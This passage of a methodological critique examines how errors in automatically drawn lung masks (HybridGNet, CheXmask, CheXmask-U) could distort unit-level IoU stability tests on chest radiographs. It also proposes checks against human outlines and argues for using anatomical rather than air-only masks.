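The objection is weaker when comparing B with H. The same program drew all the masks, and the laboratory assigned the patients at random, so mask errors should lower the scores in both groups by about the same amount. This does not hold for a second hospital. HybridGNet's lung masks agreed less with the physicians' on CheXpert (Dice scores of 0.949 and 0.958) than on VinDr-CXR (0.982 with both), and its outlines tended to be worse on films taken from front to back, which often show hospitalised patients. If a unit's IoU falls at a hospital with many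 such films, mask errors may be the cause.

Gaggion and colleagues also estimated the quality of each mask without a human outline. They trained a small model on one film and its predicted mask, applied it to reference films with known outlines, and used its Dice score on those films as the estimate. They advise users to drop masks with an estimate below 0.7. *Mask of Truth* followed this advice, and 93,203 PadChest films remained after all its exclusions. In a stability test, this cutoff can remove the unusual films on which a unit is most likely to fail. The laboratory should apply the cutoff to every group, report how many films it removed from each, and repeat the analysis without it.

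A finer approach uses the uncertainty of each part of the outline. In *CheXmask-U*, Cosarinsky, Gaggion and colleagues (2025) used a retrained HybridGNet to draw 50 versions of the outline for each film and measured how much each point on the edge moved. When they covered part of a film with a black square, the points underneath became much more uncertain than the rest. They published these estimates for all 657,566 films. The laboratory could leave out the pixels close to uncertain points, or redo the scoring with each of the 50 outlines, and call a label stable only if it stays the same. Under very heavy image noise, however, the uncertainty from one version of their network fell again, so low uncertainty does not guarantee a good outline on a very poor film.

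Human outlines allow only a small-scale check of the masks. *Segmentation of Anatomical Structures in Chest Radiographs using Supervised Methods* (van Ginneken, Stegmann and Loog) used 247 films on which two observers had outlined the lungs, heart and collarbones by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* lists another 704 films with lung masks from two tuberculosis collections. Scoring each unit against both observers' masks on the 247 films would directly measure how often changing the observer changes a label.

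Lung masks differ in what they count as lung, and more careful drawing cannot settle the difference. Some cover only the part that contains air, while others, including those in CheXmask, follow the expected anatomy and include areas that infection has turned white. If a third of a left lung is white, the anatomical mask might fill 12% of the frame and the air mask 8%. A unit that fires only on dark areas inside the part with air would then score 0.042 with the anatomical mask and 0.063 with the air mask. Air masks would make it look like a better lung detector in the patients in whom it misses the diseased part. The anatomical masks are therefore the stricter choice for this test, and the laboratory must use the same kind of mask for all groups.
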